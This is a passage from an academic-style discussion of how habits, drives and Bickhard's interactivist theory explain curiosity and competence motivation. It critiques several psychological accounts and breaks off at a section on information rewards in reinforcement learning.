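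The agent adjusts to obstacles while it acts. A person opening a jar tightens their grip when the lid slips, and may hold the lid under hot water if it will not move. Both small corrections and changes of method count as adjustments, as long as the goal stays the same.

Termination covers what happens when the effort ends. If the lid comes off, the person stops twisting and picks up a knife. Someone who kept twisting a loose lid would look compulsive. If the lid stays on, the person might grip it with a cloth, hand the jar to somebody stronger, or give up and have honey instead. Giving up makes more sense than repeating the same twist endlessly, because honey also serves the larger goal of breakfast.

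Barandiaran and Rama require only that the agent be disposed to respond in these ways. Most of the responses may never happen, since a lid can come off at the first twist. They picture the goal as a tension that holds all the possible developments together and disappears once the agent reaches the goal.

None of the requirements involves survival, so they also apply to the hard cases. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese point out how inventive people can be in pursuing a bad habit, for example when they try to smoke undetected on a long flight or smuggle drugs into a rehabilitation clinic. A hunger striker who keeps refusing food, and resumes the fast after a lapse, is just as clearly pursuing a goal. In both cases, an action can fail to achieve the person's goal even though success would bring them closer to death.

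The idea that goals attract behaviour needs a small extension to cover forbidden actions, because someone who obeys the rule "do not cross this line" isn't heading for any particular end. Barandiaran and Rama suggest treating such rules as regions that repel behaviour.

### Norms for the habit and norms for the person

A smoking habit fits the weakest claim about norms, that self-maintenance sets a standard no observer chose. Smoking strengthens the habit and abstaining weakens it, but it does not follow that smoking is good for the smoker. Barandiaran and Rama write that a single habit "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject". They see a small conflict of this kind in the infant who reaches for a toy's old hiding place. A habit on its own tends only towards its own repetition, and here repetition keeps the infant from the toy.

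On one view, norms for an agent appear only when many habits depend on one another. A person's habits of sleeping, working, cooking and seeing friends each affect whether the others can continue, much as the reactions in a cell do. An action can then be good or bad for the whole web of habits, which, unlike a single habit, is something like the person.

Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese call a habit bad if it maintains itself but harms the person's well-being by consistently overruling other habits and actions that are relevant to the situation. They imagine Alice, a professional cellist who also climbs mountains. Climbing can strain her arm and spoil a rehearsal, but it only becomes a bad habit if she consistently climbs at the expense of other things she should be doing. Playing online games becomes a bad habit when it crowds out housework, homework and friends. This can happen long before gaming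 damages the player's health, although they mention a player who died of exhaustion after playing for two days without stopping.

This improves on judging habits one at a time, because it explains how gaming can be bad for someone who is physically healthy. But the definition depends on which actions are "relevant" to a situation, and the web's self-maintenance does not determine which ones are. Suppose the gamer drops school and old friends, finds new friends who play, and gets a job testing games. The habits now support one another better, so if well-being is the coherence of the web, the gamer's well-being has improved.

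Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese could answer that the gamer's life has become narrower, since they also connect well-being with a rich and varied range of things to do. But a narrow web of habits can last as long as a rich one, so the value of variety has to come from something other than how long habits last. They acknowledge that the case of a wine lover is unclear, because the drinking supports friendships and a place in a tasting club for years and then ruins the drinker's health.

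People who change their lives are an even harder case. A woman who leaves a strict religious sect may lose her routines, her work, most of her friends and her sense of who she is. Her web of habits has largely failed to maintain itself, yet she may be right to think that leaving was the best thing she ever did. A hunger striker who dies ends both the web of habits and the body, so if the striker acted well, the reason can't be that either one persisted.

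*The Challenge of Normativity* traces the trouble to the assumption, shared by all these accounts, that norms serve to conserve an individual that already exists. Barrett had already criticised this assumption. Because of it, some enactivists have turned to the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who was interested in how individuals come into being, hoping to find norms for change. They have not yet worked out what those norms would be.

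Barandiaran and Rama do allow for people who change course. They reserve the term "intentional agency" for agents that can reorganise their own goals by committing themselves to some and giving priority to others, as the smoker who quits and the woman who leaves the sect both do. Once the smoker adopts the goal of quitting, instrumental norms apply because of that goal. Wearing a nicotine patch is a good means and keeping a packet of cigarettes in the desk is a bad one, even on the first day, when not smoking is not yet a habit. But neither the old habit nor the new one determines whether the goal was worth adopting.

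Exploration is hard to explain with norms based on habits, because a habit strengthens what an animal already does. An otter could acquire a habit of trying new riverbanks, but that habit would not explain why it tried the first ones.

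## Drives as explanations of curiosity and competence

If habit cannot explain why an otter first tried a new riverbank, an obvious alternative is a drive to explore. Psychologists proposed many such drives during the twentieth century, and their disputes show how much a drive can explain.

Any explanation of curiosity and competence has to account for what animals prefer to do, as well as why they are active. A well-fed rat could groom, sleep or walk round its nest again, but given the chance it enters a maze it has never seen, and it explores less as the maze becomes familiar. A child who can finish a jigsaw easily often asks for a harder one. A good explanation would predict when an animal explores, what it chooses and when it stops. It would also identify what produces the preference without assuming it.

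### Drives and bodily needs

According to *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019), the psychologist Robert Woodworth took the word "drive" from mechanics, where it means the supply of energy that sets a machine in motion. Clark Hull's influential 1943 theory traced all drives to four bodily needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. A lack of food, for example, causes arousal. If a hungry rat presses a lever and gets food, the arousal falls and the rat becomes more likely to press the lever again.

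Hull extended the theory with secondary reinforcement. A click that regularly comes just before food can itself become rewarding, but it stops being rewarding unless food still sometimes follows it. In principle, a few bodily needs could therefore explain a wide range of learned behaviour.

Hunger is a good explanation for eating because researchers can control it independently. They can produce hunger by withholding food and end it by feeding the animal, so they can predict whether the animal will eat before they observe it.

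Ryan and colleagues describe several experiments that did not fit Hull's theory. In 1930 Nissen observed that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach a new maze, although they had never found food there. Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that monkeys often kept working at complex puzzles without reward, and called their performance "intrinsically motivated". Butler's monkeys learned to tell stimuli apart when their only reward was a chance to look at their surroundings. When Montgomery let well-fed rats choose between a maze and their nest, they preferred the maze.

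Some psychologists tried to explain these results without adding to Hull's list of drives. They proposed that new things make animals anxious and that exploring relieves the anxiety. But frightened animals generally explore less, and Harlow observed that animals facing something new usually seemed excited rather than afraid. Montgomery's rats could also have avoided the anxiety by staying in the nest.

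Secondary reinforcement was another possible explanation: exploring might become rewarding because animals sometimes find food while doing it. But young animals explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn the connection. Butler's monkeys also stayed interested in looking around for a long time, although it never led to food. In this respect, looking around was more like food, which is rewarding in itself, than like a click that is rewarding only because it used to precede food.

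Other psychologists named new drives. Montgomery proposed an exploratory drive, Butler a visual-exploration drive, Harlow a manipulation drive, and another psychologist a drive to avoid boredom. None of these corresponds to a known bodily deficit, so researchers could not produce or measure them as they could hunger. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, warned that "we must not multiply drives beyond reason".

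### Is constant activity enough?

Hebb had earlier hoped to explain behaviour without drives. From about 1930, physiologists had evidence that nerve cells can fire without an outside stimulus. Hebb inferred that a living brain is always active, so psychologists need to explain only the direction that behaviour takes. This is close to Bickhard's view of motivation as selection among activities.

An experiment in a city school seemed to support this view. The school told its 600 or so pupils that they no longer had to do any work. Pupils who disturbed others had to go out and play, and those who behaved well could do more work. Within a day or two, all the pupils found that they preferred working, up to a point.

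A later experiment changed Hebb's mind. Bexton, Heron and Scott paid students $20 a day, plus room and board, to do nothing and to see, hear and touch very little. After four to eight hours, the students became increasingly unhappy. Some repeatedly asked to hear a recording of an old stock-market report, and one left for a hard labouring job that paid $7 or $8 a day. The students also said that after four or five hours they could no longer follow a train of thought.

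If the brain organised and motivated its own activity, the students should have been able to keep thinking. Hebb therefore accepted a general drive after all and identified it with arousal, which depends on a system in the brain stem. He compared this drive to an engine without a steering gear. The drive might help explain why the students wanted almost any stimulation, but not why a person wants the answer to a particular question.

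Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y Exploracion*, the Spanish translation of a 1966 article in *Science*, distinguishes wanting stimulation from wanting an answer. In diversive exploration, an animal seeks a suitable amount of novelty, change or complexity from any source. In specific exploration, it seeks a particular piece of information that it lacks. Berlyne uses "curiosity" only for the discomfort of lacking such information. Even a hungry rat may investigate something new before it eats, so exploration need not wait until an animal's other needs are met.

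Berlyne and colleagues tested this idea with blurred pictures, which people could replace with sharp ones by pressing a key. In preliminary results, a sharp version of the same picture was a better reward than a sharp picture of something else. Both gave the viewer something new, but only the matching picture revealed what the blurred one showed. The matching picture seemed most rewarding when the blur was moderate, so that the viewer could make many guesses but recognise nothing.

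Berlyne's curiosity is still a drive, but it explains more than the manipulation drive does because an experimenter can create a lack of information by blurring a picture, much as one can create hunger by withholding food. It is still unclear why lacking information should be uncomfortable. Berlyne suggests that the brain has to choose among competing responses and often needs more information to do so. That would make the discomfort useful, but it would not explain how the discomfort arises.

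### Competence as a motive and as a need

White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, proposed that curiosity, play and exploration share a single motive called effectance motivation, which involves pleasure in producing effects and developing one's abilities. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, explain that this motive operates when no bodily need is urgent and does not come from a deficit. It can therefore explain why a toddler who has just eaten keeps knocking over a tower of blocks.

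A single motive is a simpler explanation than a list of drives. But in the cases that led psychologists to propose this motive, they inferred it from the same behaviour they wanted it to explain.

Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory treats competence as one of three innate psychological needs, along with autonomy and connection to other people. A need, in their sense, is something people must have to thrive, as plants must have water. Researchers can look for other evidence of a need by checking whether people do well when it is met and badly when it isn't.

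Intrinsic motivation is the willingness to do an interesting task without a separate reward. In experiments, negative feedback reduced people's intrinsic motivation, and positive feedback increased it only if they felt responsible for doing well. The need for competence differs from hunger in that people who keep failing at something may stop trying, whereas hungry people look harder for food.

Deci and Ryan do not think people usually act in order to satisfy the need for competence. Play is good for children, for example, but "they do not play to feel competent". Someone who plays the piano in the evening wants to play the music and isn't doing it for the sake of mastery, although the pleasure would disappear if the piece were too hard to master.

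The need for competence may help explain why play continues or stops, but not why children play at all. To explain that, Deci and Ryan postulate that people are naturally active, inclined to grow and drawn to activities that interest them. They thereby assume much of what a theory of curiosity should explain.

It is also unclear what "competence" means in a "need for competence". In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) start from four meanings used in texts on self-determination theory: causing an effect, using a skill, performing a task well and becoming more capable. A child with a drum may enjoy making a noise, using a new technique, playing a rhythm correctly or playing better than last week. A child who wants to perform well has reason to stay with an easy rhythm, while one who wants to improve has reason to try a harder one, so a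 "need for competence" does not predict which rhythm the child will choose.

### The black-box problem

Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, argue that psychologists treat needs such as the need for competence as black boxes. This need supposedly causes people to explore, practise and seek positive feedback, but the theory does not describe how. It attributes motivated behaviour to a cause inside the person that itself has to be explained. Murayama and Jach worry that researchers will stop looking because the explanation seems complete. "People explore because they need competence" sounds like "people eat because they need food", but no known bodily deficit underlies the need for competence.

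Murayama and Jach distinguish this problem from circularity. It would be circular to infer a need for competence from exploration and then use the need to explain the exploration, if the need predicted nothing else. They think the need escapes this charge because it also predicts behaviour its proposers did not have in mind. For example, a psychologist who proposed it to explain monkeys' interest in puzzles could predict that people will seek positive feedback, and the prediction could turn out to be wrong.

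In their response to critics, Murayama and Jach compare motives to medicines that work although nobody knows how. A doctor can still predict what such a medicine will do. Similarly, a need can help predict behaviour even when the process that produces the behaviour is unknown.

The missing process also makes causal effects hard to measure. Suppose researchers want to know whether satisfying pupils' need for competence improves their marks in a mathematics exam. They would normally hold other possible causes, such as self-esteem, constant. But if self-esteem is part of the need for competence, holding it constant would remove some of the effect they want to measure. They cannot tell whether self-esteem is part of the need, because nobody has specified what the need consists of.

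### A loop in place of a need

Murayama and Jach propose that psychologists describe the mental processes that produce the behaviour. Their main example is a model of how people acquire knowledge. Applied to a gardener whose tomatoes keep splitting, it works like this:

1. The gardener notices a gap in her knowledge: she doesn't know why tomatoes split.
2. She estimates, usually without being aware of it, how rewarding the answer would be.
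3. If the expected reward is high enough, she looks for the answer.
4. She discovers that uneven watering can split tomatoes. Finding this out feels rewarding, so she places a higher value on similar information in future.
5. The answer becomes part of what she knows and makes her aware of new gaps, such as how quickly her soil dries out. The loop then starts again.

No part of the loop represents a need for competence, though after some years the gardener may be an expert and her friends may say that she has a strong need for it. Murayama and Jach conclude that the need is a label people give to a pattern in behaviour and experience that the processes in the loop cause.

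The need for competence is supposed to explain both why the gardener looks something up and why she is still learning about tomatoes ten years later. In the loop, these have separate causes. She looks something up because she expects a reward, and she keeps learning because new gaps appear in her knowledge. This suggests that an interest should fade if its answers stop raising new questions, which does not follow from a need for competence alone.

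However, the loop works only if the gardener finds information rewarding. Murayama and Jach concede that their model could be said to posit a "motivation to seek rewarding information". The model also does not specify what makes information rewarding, which might be its novelty or the uncertainty it removes. They expect such assumptions to become narrower as explanations go deeper, until few people would call them motivations. For example, many researchers see no need to posit a motive to explain why people look at an object that suddenly appears in front of them.

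This concession weakens the model's explanation of curiosity more than its explanation of competence. The loop shows how a person who seeks only rewarding information could come to look like someone who seeks mastery. But seeking information for its own sake is almost the same as curiosity, so the model assumes most of what a theory of curiosity should explain.

Murayama and Jach warn that a modeller can always add a "bonus" for whatever behaviour needs explaining, and that such a model does not explain where the behaviour comes from. A model that rewards information can improve on this if it correctly predicts which questions people pursue and when they lose interest, but it still doesn't explain why information is rewarding.

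### Replies to the critique

*Motivational constructs* (Scarantino, 2025), a commentary published with the article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, argues that motives are real causes. On an interventionist view of causation, A causes B if changing A is an effective way to change B. Making people thirsty changes how much they drink, so thirst causes drinking. By the same test, the need for competence causes exploration, even if it does so through a loop of gaps and rewards.

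Scarantino adds that the critique would rule out too many causes. If the loop left the need with no causal power, the activity of neurons would likewise leave the loop with none, and perhaps only subatomic particles would cause anything.

Murayama and Jach respond that they are not trying to eliminate motives from psychology. They accept another commentator's comparison of motives to the equator, a useful fiction with no direct effects. They also doubt that experimenters have changed the need itself. If a change in teaching leads pupils to explore more, it may have changed their mood as well as their sense of competence, so the result does not show that the need was responsible.

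This is a fair point about the evidence, but it doesn't answer the argument about neurons. Murayama and Jach's better reason for singling out broad motives is that they see no good evidence of a general brain signal that steers many different activities towards competence. Scarantino also has doubts about this particular need, because psychologists use it to explain both a rat exploring a maze and a student exploring degree subjects. The underlying processes are probably too different for one motive to be a useful scientific category.

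A motive can be a real cause and still need explaining. Scarantino agrees that psychologists should investigate the processes underlying motives, so resolving the dispute over whether motives are causes would not settle whether anyone has explained curiosity.

Two other commentators, Ezgi Ozgan and Jedediah Allen, object that the loop may only replace one large black box with several smaller ones, since noticing a gap, estimating a reward and enjoying an answer all need explanations too. They also argue that a model built from fixed parts can only rearrange those parts, so it cannot explain the new kinds of behaviour that emerge as children develop. Their alternative is Bickhard's view of motivation as selection, which still has to explain why an animal selects exploration.

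Murayama and Jach treat this partly as a charge of reductionism, and deny that they want lower-level explanations to replace higher-level ones. They call the loop just one example and welcome other kinds of models, including those in which behaviour emerges from many interacting elements. They also admit that the loop is underspecified, because it does not explain how people become aware of gaps in their knowledge.

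This response largely concedes that the smaller boxes exist, but they are still an improvement because researchers can test them one at a time. For example, researchers can check whether noticing a gap in their knowledge makes people search, and separately whether a satisfying answer makes people value similar information more.

### Three grades of explanation

Explanations of curiosity and competence can be ranked by how much of the preference they assume. The first kind names a drive, the second builds in a reward for information, and the third derives exploration from other principles.

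Some theorists explain exploration and the pursuit of mastery by positing a drive towards them, such as Harlow's manipulation drive or White's effectance motivation. Positing such a drive may support good predictions, but it doesn't explain where the preference for exploration or mastery comes from.

A theorist who builds in an information reward specifies what the agent finds rewarding, such as novelty or learning, and how the reward affects its choices. Murayama and Jach's loop is a loosely specified example. Lintunen and colleagues give more exact examples by matching each of the four meanings of competence to rewards that programmers have used in artificial agents. One program gets more reward the more its actions change what it observes, and less for situations it has met often. It would eventually stop flipping a light switch, as a toddler does. Such a theory makes detailed predictions,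 but the program seeks new effects only because a programmer rewarded them.

Derived exploration is exploration by an agent that has neither a curiosity drive nor an information reward. The theorist has to show that the exploration follows from other things, such as bodily needs and the ability to learn. An early proposal was that animals explore because exploring has led them to food. This could not explain exploration in animals too young to have learned the connection. A better explanation has to cover those animals, as well as rats that explore on a full stomach. Bickhard's account of curiosity, if it succeeds, would explain exploration as derived.

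An explanation that assumes less is not necessarily more likely to be true. Natural selection may have made novelty rewarding because animals that investigated their surroundings left more offspring. Murayama and Jach point out that such an evolutionary account addresses why a motive exists, but not what it is or how it works. If novelty itself draws rats into new mazes, an explanation that derives their exploration from something else is wrong, even if it assumes less.

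## Curiosity and competence as the pursuit of resolvable uncertainty

Bickhard tries to derive curiosity and competence motivation from constant activity, learning and emotion, and sees "no need to posit separate motivational systems or drives". Since he treats motivation as the selection of what to do next, he has to show that a safe, well-fed animal will tend to select activities that offer resolvable uncertainty, where it does not yet know how to proceed but expects to find out.

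### Preparation and learning

The same parts of the brain can do different jobs at different times, such as helping a person look for food at one moment and work on a sum the next. Bickhard compares this to a computer processor, which can use one set of circuits for different kinds of arithmetic, depending on its settings. In the brain, the settings might be local concentrations of ions and chemical transmitters. He calls the continual adjustment of these settings microgenesis. It prepares the nervous system for the next part of its interaction with the surroundings.

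A preparation can be wrong, as when someone going downstairs in the dark is ready for one more step and stumbles because their foot meets the floor too soon. In Bickhard's sense, this person anticipated another step, even if they never thought about one. An anticipation succeeds if what happens next in the nervous system stays within the range the system was ready for.

Bickhard's minimal rule for learning is that success stabilises a preparation and failure destabilises it. An animal that succeeds will probably prepare the same way next time, while one that fails will prepare somewhat differently and keep varying its preparation until something works. Bickhard accepts that mammals usually learn in more sophisticated ways, but he uses this rule to explain three simple kinds of learning.

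In habituation, an animal stops responding to something that keeps happening, such as a steady tone. Its auditory system settles into activity that matches the incoming signal and cancels it. For a simple tone, this may happen at the first relay for sound in the brain stem, while a more complex tone may need a small part of the temporal lobe. Bickhard infers that the animal is anticipating the tone, and not just blocking it, because turning the volume down arouses the animal again. A block would stop a quieter tone at least as well as a loud one.

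In classical conditioning, a rat hears the tone just before it gets a shock from the cage floor. Bickhard assumes that the nervous system cannot cancel pain as it cancels a tone. Any response that leaves the rat on the floor therefore fails and remains unstable. Jumping off when the tone sounds avoids the shock, so that response stabilises.

Hunger illustrates instrumental conditioning. Low blood sugar produces a signal that no activity within the brain can cancel and only eating will end. The animal has to learn how to get food in its own surroundings. It may start by crying as an infant and later learn to hunt or open a refrigerator.

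The shock example depends on more than accurate anticipation. A rat that has heard the tone a hundred times could anticipate the shock accurately, and if accuracy were enough, it would stay on the grid and wait. Bickhard avoids this result by assuming that no preparation can cancel pain. That is reasonable, but it means that what counts as success depends partly on how the animal's nervous system is built, not only on the learning rule.

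### Responding to one's own uncertainty

An animal that could learn only in this way would be in trouble when it met something new. Bickhard imagines it meeting its first tiger on a jungle trail. It could only vary its behaviour and see what worked, so it might wiggle a foot. It would do better with a general response, such as running from any large, strange animal. To learn such a response, the animal has to treat different strange animals as alike in some way, and one thing they have in common is that it does not know how to deal with them.

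The learning process already involves some signal of this uncertainty, because failed anticipation starts a new trial. Bickhard proposes that a copy of the signal goes back into the system as an input. The animal can then learn to deal with its own uncertainty just as it learns to deal with tones, shocks and hunger. It can learn, for example, which kinds of uncertain situation to run from and which to work through.

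Bickhard identifies emotions with these interactions. An emotion is negative if the animal expects not to resolve the uncertainty. Being uncertain how to cope with that uncertainty makes matters worse and, in the extreme case, leads to a panic attack. An emotion is positive if the animal expects to succeed. In Bickhard's two human examples, people who walk in on their own surprise birthday party resolve their uncertainty almost at once, while people starting on a complex problem of a kind they are good at expect to resolve it later.

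This is hard to accept as an account of every emotion, since someone disgusted by rotten meat usually has little uncertainty about what to do with it. Bickhard acknowledges that researchers disagree even about what an emotion is. But the derivation of curiosity can still hold if he is wrong about emotions in general. It depends on the feedback signal and on animals learning when they can expect to resolve their uncertainty, whatever we call the resulting states.

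### Three premises

In 2003 Bickhard condensed the derivation into three premises:

1. The system's processes do not cease.
2. Learning stabilises successful forms of interaction.
3. Anticipating the resolution of uncertainty is a successful emotional interaction.

He concludes that when nothing else, such as hunger, dominates, the animal will tend to engage in the activities that the third premise describes. These must be new or complex enough to make the animal uncertain, but of a kind it has learned it can usually handle. Resolving the uncertainty generally means learning how to resolve it, at least in that instance, so the animal will seek out what it has not mastered but can reasonably expect to master.

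Bickhard thinks that curiosity, competence motivation, play and aesthetic motivation are among the names people give to this one tendency. Resolving uncertainty usually requires learning, so the animal becomes more competent without any part of it having to aim at competence. He explains self-actualisation, the tendency of people to develop their potential, in a similar way. People who explore are likely to settle on activities that suit their talents and experience, so their talents develop as a result of many separate choices rather than from a further motive.

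This conclusion is more specific than the claim that learners have a general need for competence. It predicts that a child with a drum will choose a harder rhythm if she expects to get it right, lose interest once it is easy, and avoid one that seems hopeless. The theory is vaguer about when other needs take over. According to Bickhard's latest book, quoted in *Interactivism Imagined* (2026), danger, pain and hunger can override curiosity if they are "sufficiently powerful". Without a measure of how powerful they must be, the theory could fit both a hungry rat that eats at once and one that first investigates a new object.

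### Algebra and grass

Suppose two pupils face the equation x² + 6x = 16, and neither knows how to solve it. One has usually solved such problems by trying small numbers or starting with a simpler case. She is uncertain about this equation, but she knows how to look for an answer. She tries 1, then 2, which works. She may then wonder whether there is another solution, and eventually find −8. After a dozen equations like this, she will have a method and will no longer be uncertain about them. The theory predicts that she will then turn to something harder.

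The other pupil's earlier attempts ended in confusion, perhaps in front of the whole class. He sees the equation as another chance to fail and is likely to avoid algebra when he can. Bickhard explains the difference between the pupils by what they have learned to expect. A simple drive towards novelty would not explain why only one of them is drawn to the equation, since it is equally new to both.

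Expectations of success can also change with how a person approaches a problem. By starting with a simpler case, a pupil can come to expect to solve an equation that had looked hopeless. This is an example of what Bickhard calls self-scaffolding, in which people temporarily remove some demands that would make their early attempts fail.

Interest in a subject can fade and later return. A toddler may enjoy picking grass and throwing it in the air, but soon runs out of things to do with it and loses interest. If the toddler becomes a botanist, grass may become fascinating, because the botanist can ask how it reproduces or why one species grows in the shade and another does not, and has methods for finding out. In Bickhard's account of development, people build new knowledge from what they have already learned, so learning about a subject can create more resolvable uncertainty than it removes.

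Stojanov and Kulakov make a related criticism of robotics in *On Curiosity in Intelligent Robotic Systems*. They find the field's usual idea of curiosity rather one-dimensional, and blame the simple way robots represent their surroundings. A robot that can represent only a few things about grass would stay in the toddler's position however long it explored.

Interest also depends on the object. Bickhard points out that adults soon lose interest in nursery rhymes, whereas a listener can always find something new in Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. Avant-garde jazz can offer just as much, but only to people who have learned how to listen to it.

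One difficulty is that people also wonder about things they never expect to find out, such as what happened in the lost plays of Sophocles. Bickhard could answer that few people spend much time on a question they consider hopeless. He also says in a footnote to the 2003 paper that words like "curiosity" have no well-defined meaning, and that his proposal partly defines them. That is legitimate, but if "curiosity" means the pursuit of resolvable uncertainty, then cases like the lost plays cannot count against the theory.

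### Why leave what is already mastered?

A well-fed otter that has mastered one muddy bank can slide down it without trouble every time. It may expect to master a new bank too, but things could go wrong there. If the otter chooses whatever is most likely to succeed, it should stay with the first bank.

Bickhard (2006) argues that an animal with no urgent needs will choose among the kinds of interaction it expects to succeed. He infers that it will tend to choose those that create uncertainty and resolve it. But an otter also expects to succeed at a familiar bank, so the inference needs a reason why the otter would prefer a new one.

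*Interactivism Imagined* asks why a person would pursue a less certain interaction when more secure ones are available. It answers that adults can change their values, which in Bickhard's theory are goals about other goals. Someone who values creativity, for instance, has a reason to pass over the familiar option. Toddlers do not need such a value, because everything is new to them.

An animal that has mastered very little can hardly avoid uncertainty, so it will learn a great deal without looking for anything new. But toddlers soon master some games and still leave them for others. And a rat that leaves its nest for a maze probably doesn't do so because it has formed a goal about its goals.

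Bickhard's earlier version of the argument goes wrong at a similar point, when it claims that "successful forms of interaction will be learned and will be sought". The learning rule supports the first part of this claim but not the second. A driver who has learned to change a tyre will use the same method at the next puncture, but will not cause a puncture in order to use it. Likewise, an animal that has learned to resolve a certain kind of uncertainty will know what to do when it next becomes uncertain, but it need not seek out such uncertainty.

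The premises do not ensure that an uncertain animal will stay to investigate. Bickhard says that one simple way to deal successfully with uncertainty is to leave the situation that causes it. A child who walks away from a difficult puzzle has succeeded in this sense, so learning should stabilise walking away. The safest policy might be to stay somewhere completely familiar. Dylan White's *Seeking Uncertainty* discusses a similar difficulty, known as the dark-room problem, for theories on which the brain tries to predict its inputs.

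Bickhard's best reply relies on habituation. As an animal masters an activity, the activity makes fewer demands on its nervous system, just as a tone does when it becomes familiar. A driver on a well-known road can plan dinner at the same time. The rest of the nervous system stays active, so it will start other activities. Some will be easy and will soon make few demands. Others will produce uncertainty that the animal cannot resolve, and learning will destabilise them. Activities with resolvable uncertainty will occupy the animal for longer, because they demand a lot of it and its efforts keep improving its preparation for what comes next.

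On this version, the animal drifts away from what it has mastered and spends more time on what it is still learning, because that takes longer. To an observer this would look very much like curiosity, but the animal does not have to prefer uncertainty to certainty.

This reply must work without the word "rewarding", or it assumes the attraction it is meant to explain. Bickhard can use only the learning rule, which stabilises a partial success and leaves a repeated failure unstable. Even then, the reply is a better explanation of a driver's wandering thoughts than of an otter's wandering. The driver's thoughts can move on while the car stays on the same road, but for the otter to reach a new bank, its spare activity has to move its legs rather than end in a daydream or a nap.

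The first premise does not rule out sleep. A sleeping cat still breathes, digests and exchanges heat with the room, and its brain remains quite active. Living things must keep up these exchanges, but they do not have to explore. Whether idle activity usually turns into movement, and whether that movement is varied enough to reach anything new, depends on the animal.

### Is expected resolution an information reward?

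A more direct way to make the new bank preferable is to count dealing with uncertainty as a success. The otter succeeds at sliding on either bank, but on the new one it also succeeds in dealing with its own uncertainty. If two successes are better than one, it should choose the new bank.

The wording of the 2003 paper suggests this reading. Bickhard counts the *anticipation* of resolving uncertainty as a success, so an animal can succeed before it has resolved anything. Entering a situation with resolvable uncertainty would then be immediately attractive. This would explain why people can look forward to a puzzle as well as feel relieved when they finish it.

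But the learning rule does not add up successes. It keeps what works and unsettles what fails. Since both banks work, the rule gives the otter no reason to choose the new one. For the otter to choose it, we have to add a second rule, that an activity becomes more attractive when it includes uncertainty the animal expects to resolve. This second rule functions as an information reward, even if no part of the nervous system calculates a total.

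Bickhard explains curiosity with the same kind of success that he uses to explain other learning. An animal is uncertain when it cannot properly prepare for what comes next. Resolving the uncertainty lets it prepare successfully again, and successful preparation is what learning stabilises in every other case, from tones to hunger.

This is a good defence of counting resolution as a success once the animal is uncertain. It doesn't show that becoming uncertain and then resolving the uncertainty is better than having been certain throughout. A hungry person succeeds by eating, but someone who was never hungry hasn't failed at anything. People sometimes skip lunch before a feast, but probably because they expect to enjoy the food more. That enjoyment is separate from the end of hunger, and Bickhard's account would need to include a similar pleasure in resolving uncertainty.

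The comparison with hunger also shows that Bickhard has to assume, without saying so, that an animal's uncertainty signal persists until the animal deals with its cause, as hunger does. If the animal could habituate to the signal as it does to a tone, it could learn to ignore its uncertainty and would have no reason to resolve it. But Bickhard also has to assume that uncertainty differs from hunger, because animals are supposed to seek uncertainty and not hunger. His three premises do not explain this difference.

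Expectation might explain part of this. An animal that expects to resolve its uncertainty is in a different state from one that does not, and perhaps that state is not unpleasant in the way hunger is. But the otter needs more than the absence of unpleasantness to prefer the new bank. If the state is attractive, the theory has to explain why, and it would be circular to answer that animals seek such states.

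### Where the feedback signal comes from

The derivation also assumes that an animal can respond to its own uncertainty. Bickhard writes that evolution has provided this ability. The tiger example illustrates why it would be useful, but he does not derive it from self-maintenance or learning.

*Giving Naturalism a Chance* (Campbell, 2014) describes knowing, learning and emotions as abilities that evolved one after another. Campbell, who has worked with Bickhard on the theory, says that a bacterium may be capable of knowing, in the theory's very basic sense, and a flatworm may be capable of learning. If this sequence is right, some animals maintain themselves and learn but have no emotions. So according to the theory, self-maintenance and learning are not enough for curiosity.

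The feedback might not need a special pathway. In a brain whose regions constantly influence one another, a region with unstable preparations would disturb its neighbours, which would have to learn to deal with the disturbance as they do with any other input. But the animal could develop general responses only if a tiger and a bear caused disturbances similar enough for it to treat them alike. Ordinary connections between brain regions might make this possible, but we would have to study brains to find out.

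Relying on evolution does not seriously weaken Bickhard's account. He wants to explain curiosity without assuming it, and the tiger example does not mention it. Natural selection could have favoured the feedback because it helped animals escape unfamiliar dangers. Curiosity would then be a by-product of an ability that evolved for another reason. This would explain more than just saying that animals evolved a drive to explore.

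Natural selection could also have made exploration attractive directly, and nothing in the derivation rules this out. The two possibilities differ on which animals are likely to be curious. Bickhard thinks the simplest version of his model of emotion might fit reptiles. On his account, an animal that can learn but cannot respond to its own uncertainty should not be curious. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, however, proposes that curiosity directly motivates investigative behaviour, whether innate or learned. This is meant to allow for curiosity in a very wide range of animals. Good evidence of curiosity in flatworms would therefore favour this theory over Bickhard's account, unless flatworms can also respond to their own uncertainty.

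### How much the derivation assumes

Bickhard's premises give a plausible explanation of why an animal that finds something unfamiliar in a safe place might stay and investigate, even though leaving would also end its uncertainty. The animal has learned that it can usually work such things out, so it has a response ready other than running away. This explanation uses neither a curiosity drive nor an information reward, so in the ranking of explanations by how much they assume, it belongs with those that derive exploration from other principles.

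It is harder to tell whether the theory also derives the claim that the animal will look for something unfamiliar. It does if habituation and constant activity are enough to move the otter to a new bank. If the otter goes because the expected resolution of uncertainty makes the new bank more attractive, the theory builds in a reward for information. In that case, it is less exact than most theories of that type, since Bickhard does not specify how to measure uncertainty or weigh it against hunger. Campbell concedes that interactivism's answers so far are likely to strike psychologists as "generalized and programmatic".

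A working model could help decide between the two readings. Georgeon and Ritter (2011), in *An intrinsically-motivated schema mechanism to model and simulate emergent cognition*, built an agent on related ideas about knowledge and action. It learns regularities in its environment and assembles sequences of behaviour that fit them. But its designers gave it its motives, as "inborn proclivities", so the model does not test whether such motives could arise from learning. A suitable test would use an agent that receives a signal of its own uncertainty, learns by Bickhard's rule and has no built-in attraction to uncertainty. After it had mastered one activity, the experimenters would give it access to another it could learn and see whether it ever left the first.

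## Theories that build information seeking into the objective

Most work on information rewards belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to prefer those that bring more reward. Rewards for finishing a task may be so rare that an agent acting at random never finds one, so designers add a reward for gaining information, which the agent can receive before it finishes the task. To write a formula for this reward, they have to specify what kind of information counts.

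### Prediction error and learning progress

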